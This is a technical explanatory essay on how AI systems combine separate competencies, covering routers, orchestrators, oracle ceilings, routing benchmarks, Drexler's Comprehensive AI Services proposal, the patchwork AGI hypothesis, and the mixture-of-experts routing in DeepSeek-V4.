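# How AI systems combine separate competencies into broad capability

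## What it means to combine competencies

A *competence* is the ability to do one kind of task well, such as proving theorems, reading images or moving a robot arm. An AI system can become broad in two ways. One neural network can learn many kinds of task, or a developer can join separate parts that each do something well. Most large products do some of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. Joining separate parts requires a way to decide which part does what and a format in which the parts can pass work to each other.

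A user might upload a company's annual report as a PDF and ask for a short summary of how fast sales have grown, when the sales figures appear only in a bar chart. To answer, the AI system has to read the bars, compute a growth rate from them and write the summary.

A single model can work with both the text and the visual content of a PDF. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, software converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. Performance varies by model. On Chartography, Surge AI's test of professional chart reading, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%.

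A *router* makes that choice automatically and sends the whole request to one model. An *orchestrator* divides the request among several models, called its *workers*, and combines their results. It might have one worker read the figures from the chart and another calculate the growth rate, then use both results to write the summary. One model can also handle the whole request with tools, which are ordinary programs it can call. The model then reads the chart, uses a calculator for the arithmetic and writes the summary.

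### Models and their training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many language models now also accept images.

The *weights* are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training changes them in small steps whenever the output misses its target. The weights store everything the model has learned, and they normally stay the same once people start using it.

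The *context window* is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the request, the pages of the PDF and any results from other parts. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of the model by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The window also limits how many parts can report to one model. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calculates that the model can read at most *W*/*m* messages at once, where *W* is the size of the window and *m* the length of each message, both in tokens. A hundred reports of 10,000 tokens each would fill a window of 1 million tokens and leave no room for the request.

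Developers can also train a finished model further. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, mentions a general model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits mathematics and code because a program can often check the result. Both methods change the model's weights. Routers, orchestrators and tools don't have to, so a developer can add them to somebody else's model.

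### Components and the joints between them

A *component* is any part that supplies a competence, whether a piece of a network, a whole model, a tool or an agent. An *agent* is a model that repeatedly acts (by searching the web, for example), receives the result and chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines the term similarly, but usage varies a lot. The software developer Willison complained in a post, also titled *Building effective agents*, that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

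Routers can be very simple. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of routing for large language models (LLMs), describes some that choose a model by the length of a query or the rarity of its words, and others that learn from records of which models answered which queries correctly. Many routers use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, with similar inputs getting similar lists. RouterDC, one of the systems in the survey, learns an embedding for each model as well as each query, and sends the query to the model whose embedding is most similar. A related method, the cascade, tries a small, cheap model first and moves on to a larger one only if the answer looks poor.

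An *interface* is the agreed form in which components exchange work, such as plain text, a structured call to a tool, a formal language or a list of numbers inside a network. The choice of form affects whether the next component can use what it receives. If the chart reader in the PDF example returns the sentence "sales rose strongly", a calculator has no figures to work with, even if the model read the bars accurately. A table of years and amounts would supply them.

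Three questions distinguish these arrangements and apply to every case that follows: what selects the component, what passes between components, and whether training fixes the connection or the system makes it while running. A router, which is separate from the models, selects a model and passes on the user's request unchanged, and the system makes a new connection for each request. With a calculator, the model decides when to call it, sends a calculation, and receives a number. The model may or may not have practiced using calculators in training.

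### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose a test has 50 maths questions and 50 law questions. Model A solves 45 maths questions and 20 law questions, and model B solves 20 maths questions and 45 law questions. Each scores 65, so the *best single component* scores 65. A combination of the two must score higher than that to be worth having, unless the aim is only to save money.

A router that always recognises the subject sends maths to A and law to B, and scores 90. If it picks the right model only with probability *r*, the expected score is 90*r* + 40(1 − *r*), because the wrong model still solves 40% of what it gets. A router that is right 80% of the time scores 80, and one that is right half the time scores 65, the same as either model alone.

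The limit could be higher than 90, since B may solve some of the maths questions that A misses. The *oracle ceiling* is the share of tasks that at least one component solves, which is the most that perfect selection could reach. It depends on *complementarity*, the degree to which the components succeed on different tasks. If A solves every maths question that B solves, and B solves every law question that A solves, the ceiling is 90. If their errors are independent, both models fail on a given question with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the ceiling is 94.

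| | Maths (of 50) | Law (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Model B | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Router, always right | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Router, right 80% of the time | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Router, right half the time | 32.5 | 32.5 | 65 |
| Oracle ceiling, successes in the weak subject all shared | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Oracle ceiling, independent errors | 47 | 47 | 94 |

A router that uses only a question's subject cannot get past 90. Reaching 94 requires a way to tell when A is wrong and B is right on a particular maths question. A program that checks proofs or runs tests on code can sometimes do that, but questions of law seldom have an equivalent.

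Voting is the obvious substitute, but it can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The best single model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote among 15 models got only 84.3%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a shared mistake often won the vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency across hundreds of models, and it was stronger among the more accurate ones. The figure of 94 in the example assumes independence, so it probably overstates how well real models would do.

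### How much real selection gains

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested something close to the example with real models. Fourteen models answered 294 questions of seven types, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each model twice on every question and counted an answer only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 right. Using one fixed model for each task type got 266, and choosing the best model for each question would have got 274. A lookup table with seven rows therefore gained 21 of the 29 extra correct answers available from model selection. A variant of the table that also split by language and took price into account got 262 right at $3.33 per run, against $7.69 for the best single model. The tables' scores are somewhat inflated, since Lee chose and scored the tables on the same questions, and 5.37% of the individual results changed between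 two identical runs.

Results with learned routers are less encouraging. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes the ceiling as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong (0.06 in the example with independent errors). For 15 models on a mix of fairly easy tests, the best single model scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, the figures were 85.0% and 97.0%. Chen then tried four routers on the easier mix. The best closed about 9% of the gap between the top single model and the ceiling, with an error margin that includes zero. One that used a language model to choose sent every question to the top single model. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports similar results from 33 models and 21 datasets. The models complement each other strongly, but several recent routers, including commercial ones, do not reliably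 beat a simple baseline.

Lee and Chen may disagree less than it appears. Lee's questions range from coding to instruction following, and the type of task is easy to identify from the request. Chen argues that the routers are weak because the prompt gives little indication of which model will be right when strong models disagree. Routing should therefore help when competence varies with something visible in the input, as it does with the subject in the example of A and B.

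There is less to gain when every model in the pool is already strong on the test. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best of three models solved 96.13% of the problems. Choosing the most promising model for each problem would have raised that to 97.40%, and counting a problem as solved if any answer from any model was correct would have added about 0.6 points more. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models on three tests and found gaps of 3.5 to 27.8 points between the best model and the ceiling, even at the largest compute budget.

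### Dividing a task

The ceiling applies to any method that returns one component's answer, such as a router, a cascade or a vote. It does not apply to an orchestrator, which can assemble an answer that no component would have produced alone. For example, an orchestrator can produce the sales summary by combining a chart reader that writes badly with a good writer that cannot see images.

But in division, unlike selection, each step depends on the one before. If the chart reader is right 90% of the time and the calculation is right 90% of the time when its inputs are, both succeed together 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, assuming independent errors. Ten such steps in a row succeed about 35% of the time. Without independence, two steps that each work on 90% of documents could both succeed on anywhere from 80% of documents, if they never fail on the same ones, to 90%, if they always do. Anthropic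 warns that agents can compound their errors in this way, and suggests that developers put programmed checks between the steps of a fixed sequence. A check that catches an impossible sales figure before the calculation starts can raise the overall success rate, provided that some part of the system can then correct the figure.

### Comparing at equal cost

An orchestrator with five workers makes at least five times as many model calls as a single model that answers once. More computation often improves a single model too, so a higher score for the combination may come entirely from the extra computation. A *compute-matched comparison* rules out that explanation by giving the combination and the single component the same amount of computation.

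Debate among copies of a model can improve on a single run yet score lower than a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed published figures for 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single run of one model averaged 67.0%. A debate, in which five copies of the model answered and then revised their answers after reading each other's, averaged 71.5%. A majority vote over the five opening answers averaged 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

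Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents add no information about the right answer if every agent starts from the same evidence and none can consult an outside tool. The messages only add computation, which could instead be used for voting. When agents have different documents, messages can add information, but the agents still have to pass on what they know and use it correctly.

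Matching the computation that two systems use is hard in practice. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with chains of agents under equal limits on thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. With 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.1% as a single agent and 50.7% as a chain on FRAMES, a set of questions that each need several facts. With 100 tokens, the chain led by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote nearly four times as many visible words, so the two did not do equal work. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends that developers try a single agent first and keep its score as the baseline.

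The first case is Drexler's proposal of many narrow services matched to tasks. The next two are DeepSeek-V4, with its sub-networks and merged specialist models, and an experiment in which skills that work alone fail together. The later cases are the router in GPT-5; Sakana Fugu, a model that directs other models; the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools; speech and robot systems; and Anthropic's teams of research agents. The cases run roughly from connections inside a single network to connections between whole agents, because the parts in later cases have usually had less training together and so depend more on the router, orchestrator or interface that connects them.

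## Drexler's proposal of many narrow services matched to tasks

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is an influential proposal for building broad AI capability out of narrow parts. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a growing collection of services, which he called *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS. Earlier studies of very capable AI had typically pictured a single agent with its own goals. In CAIS, each service performs some range of tasks, and some services develop new ones. Much of the report concerns safety and strategy, but section 39 explains how a collection of narrow services could work as one broad system.

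Drexler started from the AI of the late 2010s, which used different networks to recognise faces, play Go, translate text and predict the properties of molecules. He thought it would be surprising if one design were best for all of these tasks. He also argued that knowledge falls into clusters. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little in common from day to day, so he saw little benefit in merging them into one system. Broad capability would then have to come from a mechanism that finds the right service for each task.

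### Tasks, tiles and gaps

Drexler pictures each task as a point in a space whose many dimensions represent the ways tasks differ. Similar tasks lie close together, so translating a contract from French is near translating one from Spanish and far from steering a robot arm.

A service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A service that translates only contracts is a small tile, and a general translator is a larger one. The breadth of the collection depends on the area the tiles cover together, so it can be very broad even if every tile is small. A gap between tiles contains tasks that no existing service can do.

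When no existing service covers a task, a slower kind of service acts as a backstop and builds the missing one. Drexler's first candidate is *metalearning*, in which a system uses experience with earlier tasks to learn new ones more efficiently. He treats a metalearning system as a large tile with a long delay. It can eventually handle any task in its region, but the first use requires data, computation and time for training. He places AI research and development systems behind it as a still broader and more expensive backstop. These systems search for suitable network designs, training methods and datasets.

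Drexler's claim that such a collection would itself be a general intelligence depends on the backstop. He takes general intelligence to include the capacity to learn an indefinitely broad range of things, and a fixed set of services cannot do this. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes a less demanding standard, by which an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules, one for retinal diseases, another for supply chains and so on, would already count as general intelligence. Drexler's definition would also require a way to add new modules.

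### Sending a task to the nearest service

Drexler wrote that this picture would stay useful even if his suggested mechanism for implementing it turned out not to be the best. In that mechanism, training would embed tasks and services in the same vector space, so that each task lands near the services that do it well. A task's embedding might encode the kind of work (vision, planning or language), the subject, the form of the output, and constraints such as speed or model size. A developer could use the match to connect a service permanently to a stream of similar tasks, or the system could look for the nearest service each time a task arrives.

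The usual measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*. For a task vector **t** and a service vector **s**, it is

cos(**t**, **s**) = (**t** · **s**) / (|**t**| |**s**|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with very many dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score suggests a real relationship.

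Suppose the space has only three dimensions, for images, prose and numbers. The task of reading sales figures from a bar chart has the vector (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Three services are available, each with a vector of length 5.

| Service | Vector | **t** · **s** | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reader | (4, 0, 3) | 8 + 0 + 6 = 14 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Table summariser | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
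| Photo captioner | (3, 4, 0) | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The chart reader is nearest, so it gets the task. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions. Training sets the coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely has a meaning as clear as "images".

Drexler had good evidence that the method would be fast enough. One search algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. He also pointed out that neural networks already performed similar operations internally, for example in mixture-of-experts layers, which the next case examines. This evidence did not test whether the service nearest to a task would be competent at it.

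### What nearness cannot settle

Some service is always nearest, even if none can do the task. If a user wants to remove the background from a photo, the task vector might be (1, 0, 0). The chart reader scores 0.8 and comes first, although it cannot edit photos. To recognise when no service is suitable, the system needs a minimum score, such as 0.9, below which it turns to the backstop. If the minimum is too low, the system will send tasks to services that fail, and if it is too high, the system will build services it already has.

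Nearness can also be a poor guide to quality. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) covers nearly 10,000 real agents and measures how relevant each one is by running it on tasks. Methods that compared the text of a request with the text of an agent's description often failed to find the agent that performed best. Drexler's proposal was more demanding, since it called for optimising embeddings until the distance between a task and a service predicts performance. RouterDC, the router described earlier that learns an embedding for each model, comes closer to this. But such training requires records of past performance, which new services lack.

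Matching is harder when a task needs several services in order. In the earlier example of the annual report, the user asks for a short summary of how fast sales have grown and never mentions a chart. If the system computes the embedding from those words alone, the vector might be (0, 4, 3). The table summariser then scores 0.96, the photo captioner 0.64 and the chart reader 0.36. The chart reader scores lowest, but it has to run first to supply the figures for the summary. Calling the two nearest services instead of one would add only the photo captioner.

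The same thing happens in real collections of tools. In *LIBRA* (2026), a similarity search for a request about a phone alarm ranked the tool that updates alarms first, but ranked the login tool that has to run before it 28th. In a set of chemistry tools, the top-ranked tool depended on one that converts between two notations for molecules, which ranked 169th. The search worked as intended in both cases, because it looks for tools similar to the request, and logging in is a different operation from changing an alarm. *LIBRA* records which tools depend on which, so that a prerequisite can be found even if it doesn't resemble the request.

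A longer shortlist would help somewhat. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) tested several ways of finding tools on 345 requests that each need at least two tools. Of the tools that one method missed, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th. A list of 50 would have included them, but the model would also have had to read about many irrelevant tools. Another approach is to plan and search repeatedly. In *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026), a planning system given the task "modify password" also found the tool that issues the user token required by the password tool, although the request does not mention a token.

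These remedies add some of an orchestrator's work to the search. Drexler expected high-level services to delegate tasks and coordinate narrower services, but similarity between vectors does not explain how they would do it. In 2023 he described the task-space model as a relatively "flat" organisation of services, and wrote that more stable patterns of delegation matched current developments better.

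### The foundation-model objection

Drexler published the report shortly before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drexler therefore missed the importance of *foundation models*. Developers train a foundation model once on very broad data and then adapt it to many tasks with comparatively little computation. According to the post, CAIS implies that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, which becomes extremely wasteful when training each one to perform adequately takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

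The post illustrates this with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and only $1.099 trillion with the general model. Automation would then arrive in one large step instead of spreading slowly from task to task, and the few companies that could afford the general model would dominate.

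The post concedes that Drexler may not have meant training from scratch, and the report does suggest that a service close to a new task could be a candidate for fine-tuning. The picture of tiles also still works, with a foundation model as a very large tile and fine-tuning as a way to fill gaps with little extra training. But Drexler's expectation about the size of the tiles has aged badly. He had written that it was difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. By 2023 he accepted that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that one general system would be more complex than a set of services. He also noted, in his own favour, that a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role.

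The post predicts that specialisation will continue because a general model is more expensive to run. A company that needs only translation would fine-tune a model and then compress it as far as the task allows. But an AI chief executive might need to be as general as possible.

When *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter went further than the post, arguing that the field could have become modular but had instead produced three big labs with three big foundation models. The post's author replied that human assistants are general too, yet human work is divided into specialised jobs. The commenter agreed that millions of different fine-tuned models held by different companies would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast, but did not expect that for the largest models.

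General models have remained central since then, but they are not interchangeable. Lee showed this with gains from using a fixed model for each type of task.

### Generality as a specialised role

Drexler's June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the general model a definite place in his scheme. Large models interpret requests, keep track of context and direct smaller specialists, which supply depth in particular domains. The general model specialises in coordinating capabilities that it does not itself contain, so choosing the right requests matters more than having the answers. One of his examples is Biomni, in which a language model directs a large set of biomedical tools and databases. Drexler admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become.

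An orchestrator partly solves the problem of order. It can open the annual report, find that the sales figures appear only in a chart, and call the chart reader before the summariser. But the orchestrator is itself a broad model, which the 2019 proposal was meant to avoid, and the system can now fail if that model plans badly.

### The quadratic cost argument

In 2025, Drexler argued for many specialist models partly because smaller models take less computation to train. He calculates that the computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters (weights) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each.

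Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the rule of thumb that followed from Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For the best use of a training budget, *D* should be about 20*N*. Substituting this gives

*C* ≈ 6*N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

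A model one tenth of the size therefore takes one hundredth as much computation to train. The 500-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a 50-billion-parameter model 3 × 10²³, and a 5-billion-parameter model 3 × 10²¹. Drexler's numbers are correct if the rule holds. The 100 medium-sized models have 5 trillion parameters in total and the 10,000 small ones have 50 trillion, which fits his claim that specialists offer 10 to 100 times the information capacity. He also expects them to do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

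However, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reducing training error with a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a small model for much longer. Alibaba trained every model in its Qwen3 family on over 30 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). If models of all sizes are trained on the same amount of text, training compute grows in proportion to model size rather than its square.

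| Size of each model | Number for the same budget, at 20 tokens per parameter | Total parameters | Number for the same budget, with equal text for all | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1 | 0.5 trillion | 1 | 0.5 trillion |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion | 10 | 0.5 trillion |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion | 100 | 0.5 trillion |

If each small model trains on as much text as the large one, the small models still take less compute to run, but they no longer have more parameters in total. Qwen3-8B, one of Drexler's examples of a capable small model, has about 8 billion parameters and trained on at least 3,750 tokens per parameter, nearly 190 times the ratio his calculation assumes. Much of its strength may come from training that the calculation leaves out.

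The supply of text is another difficulty. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, the 10,000 small models would train on 100 billion tokens each, or 1,000 trillion altogether, about 30 times the text used for Qwen3. If the models reuse the same text, they will learn many of the same things, and their combined parameter count will overstate how much they have learned in total.

Transfer between domains also matters, because a cardiology model and a contract-law model both have to learn grammar and basic arithmetic. Drexler's calculation counts the cost of this learning separately for each model. Suppose that a share *s* of each model's cost goes on common material, and that a developer can pay for this once and reuse the result. Then *n* models cost *s* + *n*(1 − *s*) times as much as one. A hundred models cost 100 times as much as one if *s* is 0, 50.5 times if *s* is 0.5, and about 1.1 times if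 *s* is 0.999, the value implied by the prices in the 2023 post. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and the post depends on *s*, which neither measures.

A high value would make specialists easy to produce if developers fine-tune them from a shared base model. Drexler accepts fine-tuning as one way to make them, but the 2023 post warns that flaws in a base model could carry over into everything built on it. Specialists with a common base would probably share more mistakes than models trained separately, and so complement each other less.

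The budget also leaves out the orchestrator. Drexler compares the small models with one large model, but his design needs both. A 500-billion-parameter orchestrator with 100 specialists of 50 billion parameters each would take twice as much compute to train as the orchestrator alone.

Drexler acknowledges two further difficulties, which he blames for the limited results so far. Making a specialist requires someone to choose a domain, select the data and judge the output, but people who know medicine or engineering seldom know how to train models. The system also has to pick the right specialists and preserve context as work passes between them. Drexler expects AI assistance to reduce both difficulties, but he does not estimate by how much. The essay's survey of companies that already use orchestration is weak support because it is an AI-written summary that he did not check and asks readers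 not to cite as fact.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that AI systems with multiple components have become dominant. But one general model with a search engine and a calculator is also a system with multiple components, so the dominance of such systems does not show that developers are moving knowledge from general models into specialists.

Other researchers have since made similar proposals. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) presents coordinated groups of specialised models as a more attainable and sustainable route to the practical benefits expected from general AI. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) use mathematical derivations to argue that systems of agents with different strengths can handle a varied mix of tasks more efficiently than a single model fitted to all of them.

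### Patchwork AGI

Drexler describes how developers could organise services into a general system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider whether such a system might arise without anyone designing it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that this level of capability may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, where no single agent is general. They are concerned that nobody might notice at first, because most safety methods test one model at a time.

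One example is a financial analysis. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

The hypothesis requires the agents' skills to differ. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to follow from differences in the tools and control software that developers build around models. Software that makes an agent better in one domain can make it worse elsewhere. The agents also need ways to find each other and common protocols for exchanging work, such as the Model Context Protocol. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later, if at all.

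Businesses also have a financial reason to build such networks. The most capable models are too expensive for most everyday tasks, so companies often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Capability might then grow gradually as companies add agents, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even emerge without a central orchestrator, if agents can delegate to one another or buy each other's services. People might fill some of the gaps, and the researchers would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and people did only narrow pieces of work.

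A single model becoming general first would be the simplest evidence against the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues support their view by noting that individual models are uneven and struggle with long tasks, citing a finding that most models could handle software tasks only up to about three hours long. That limit is out of date. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now complete half of tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Models may remain uneven, but single agents depend less on others for long tasks than they did in 2025.

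Evidence that networks of agents gain mainly from doing more work at once would also count against the hypothesis. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since many are the same general model with different instructions. Their efficiency gains as a group therefore often come from working in parallel. The researchers consider it unclear whether this will change. They also note that as a group with fixed resources grows, it eventually uses more of them for communication and coordination, which limits the useful size of a network.

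Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely solve tasks, across many domains, that no single agent in it can solve. This ability is not enough to establish that the agents' skills complement each other. In the financial example, Agent A may need B and D only because it has no search tool and cannot run code. A fairer test would compare the network with its best single agent, given every tool in the network and the same amount of compute. If that agent did as well as the network, dividing the work among agents would have added no competence, though it might still save time.

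## Routing inside one network: the expert layers of DeepSeek-V4

A *mixture-of-experts* layer in a neural network contains many small sub-networks, or *experts*, and a router that runs only a few of them on each token. Drexler cited such layers to support his proposal. Today's language models use a form of the layer that Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017).

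The design is now standard. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call it the dominant choice for scaling language models, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, call it ubiquitous. DeepSeek-V4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and recent Qwen and GLM models all use it. These are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

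DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 in two sizes (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (about 3%) are active for any one token. V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion (about 5%) are active.

### Following one token

DeepSeek-V4 represents each token as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers (61 in V4-Pro and 43 in V4-Flash). Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each token's vector separately. A *dense* model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token uses all of it. V4 replaces that network with a set of experts.

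Let **x** be the token's vector when it reaches the experts. The router holds a vector **w**ᵢ for each expert *i*, which it learns in training, and gives the expert an *affinity score*:

*s*ᵢ = √softplus(**w**ᵢ · **x**), where softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*ᶻ)

The score is high when the token's vector points in a direction the router associates with that expert. Softplus makes every score positive, and the square root slows the growth of the largest ones. The previous model, DeepSeek-V3, used a function that keeps scores between 0 and 1.

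The router then selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *S* is the selected set, each expert in it gets the weight

*g*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (sum of *s*ⱼ over all *j* in *S*)

and the output of the layer is

**y** = *E*_shared(**x**) + sum of *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(**x**) over all *i* in *S*

Here *E*ᵢ(**x**) is the vector that expert *i* produces. The *shared expert* runs on every token, so it can store what is useful for nearly all tokens so that the other experts don't each have to learn it.

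Suppose a layer has four experts, the router selects two, and the token's vector is (1, 2).

| Expert | Router vector | **w** · **x** | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.46 | 0.56 | (5, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.15 | 0.44 | (0, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.83 | – | does not run |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.56 | – | does not run |

If the shared expert produces (1, 1), the layer's output is (1, 1) + 0.56 × (5, 0) + 0.44 × (0, 5) = (3.8, 3.2). The layer saves computation by not running C and D, though they still take up memory. A test configuration for V4-Pro on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also multiplies the selected experts' weights by 2.5, which this example leaves out.

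In V4-Pro, each layer has 384 experts besides the shared one, and the router selects six of them. In V4-Flash, it selects six from 256. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to pick six experts out of 384, and the router makes a new selection for every token in every layer.

The experts hold nearly all of the model's weights. Each one in V4-Pro consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million weights. There are 384 experts in each of 61 layers, for a total of 1.55 trillion weights. The seven that run in each layer account for about 28 billion of the 49 billion active weights, and the rest are in attention and other parts. All the experts still have to be in memory, since the next token may need any of them. DeepSeek stores their weights at four bits each, which takes about 770 gigabytes.

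This router receives much less information than one that chooses between whole models, because its input is a single token's vector rather than the user's request as a unit. The parts also pass vectors to each other, and these have no meaning outside the network. The router and the experts are trained together, so neither would work with parts from another model.

### Why the experts need balancing

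Without some correction, the router sends most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to be useful early in training gets more tokens, so it improves faster and then gets even more. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) credits Shazeer and colleagues with this observation. Uneven use also slows the model down, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the one with the most work.

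In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) measured how much balancing matters. They trained small models on Reddit discussions and compared their *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A dense model scored 24.90. Replacing one of its feed-forward networks with 64 experts and a learned router lowered the score to 24.80 without balancing and 23.65 with it, so nearly all of the benefit of the experts depended on using them evenly.

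The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common version:

*L* = *n* × (sum of *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ over all *n* experts)

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with certainty, the penalty is 4. Training now has two goals, and the penalty can push the weights away from the values that best predict the next token.

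DeepSeek relies mainly on a different method, which adds a bias to each expert's score. The bias affects which experts the router selects but not how much weight they get. During training, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones, in steps of 0.001. Suppose that in the example B has been overused, so its bias has fallen to −0.2, while C's has risen to 0.2. B now scores 0.95 and C scores 1.03, so the router selects A and C, although B is a better match for the token than C. The router still calculates the weights from the original scores of 1.46 and 0.83, which gives 0.64 and 0.36. DeepSeek also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

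Even with balancing, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the training error. These always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and the routing seemed to make those values more extreme. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights than the rest of the calculation used. This made training about 20% slower while it was on, so the software switched it on only after a jump and later switched it off. DeepSeek cannot fully explain why the remedy works.

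### Early layers that choose by token alone

In the first three layers of both V4 models, a fixed *hash* of the token's identity chooses the experts, rather than the router's scores. NVIDIA, which has its own implementation of V4, describes the hash as a lookup table that lists the experts for every token in the vocabulary. So the token "bank" gets the same six experts in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

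Context still has some effect, because attention has already added information from nearby words to the vector that the six experts receive. A learned gate also still sets how much weight each expert gets, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *DeepSeek-V4*.

Roller and colleagues, who introduced this method, tried several ways of assigning each token to one of 64 experts in a single layer.

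| How the layer picks an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model, no experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router with balancing | 23.65 |
| Fixed table, filled at random | 23.22 |
| Fixed table, balanced by how common tokens are | 23.16 |
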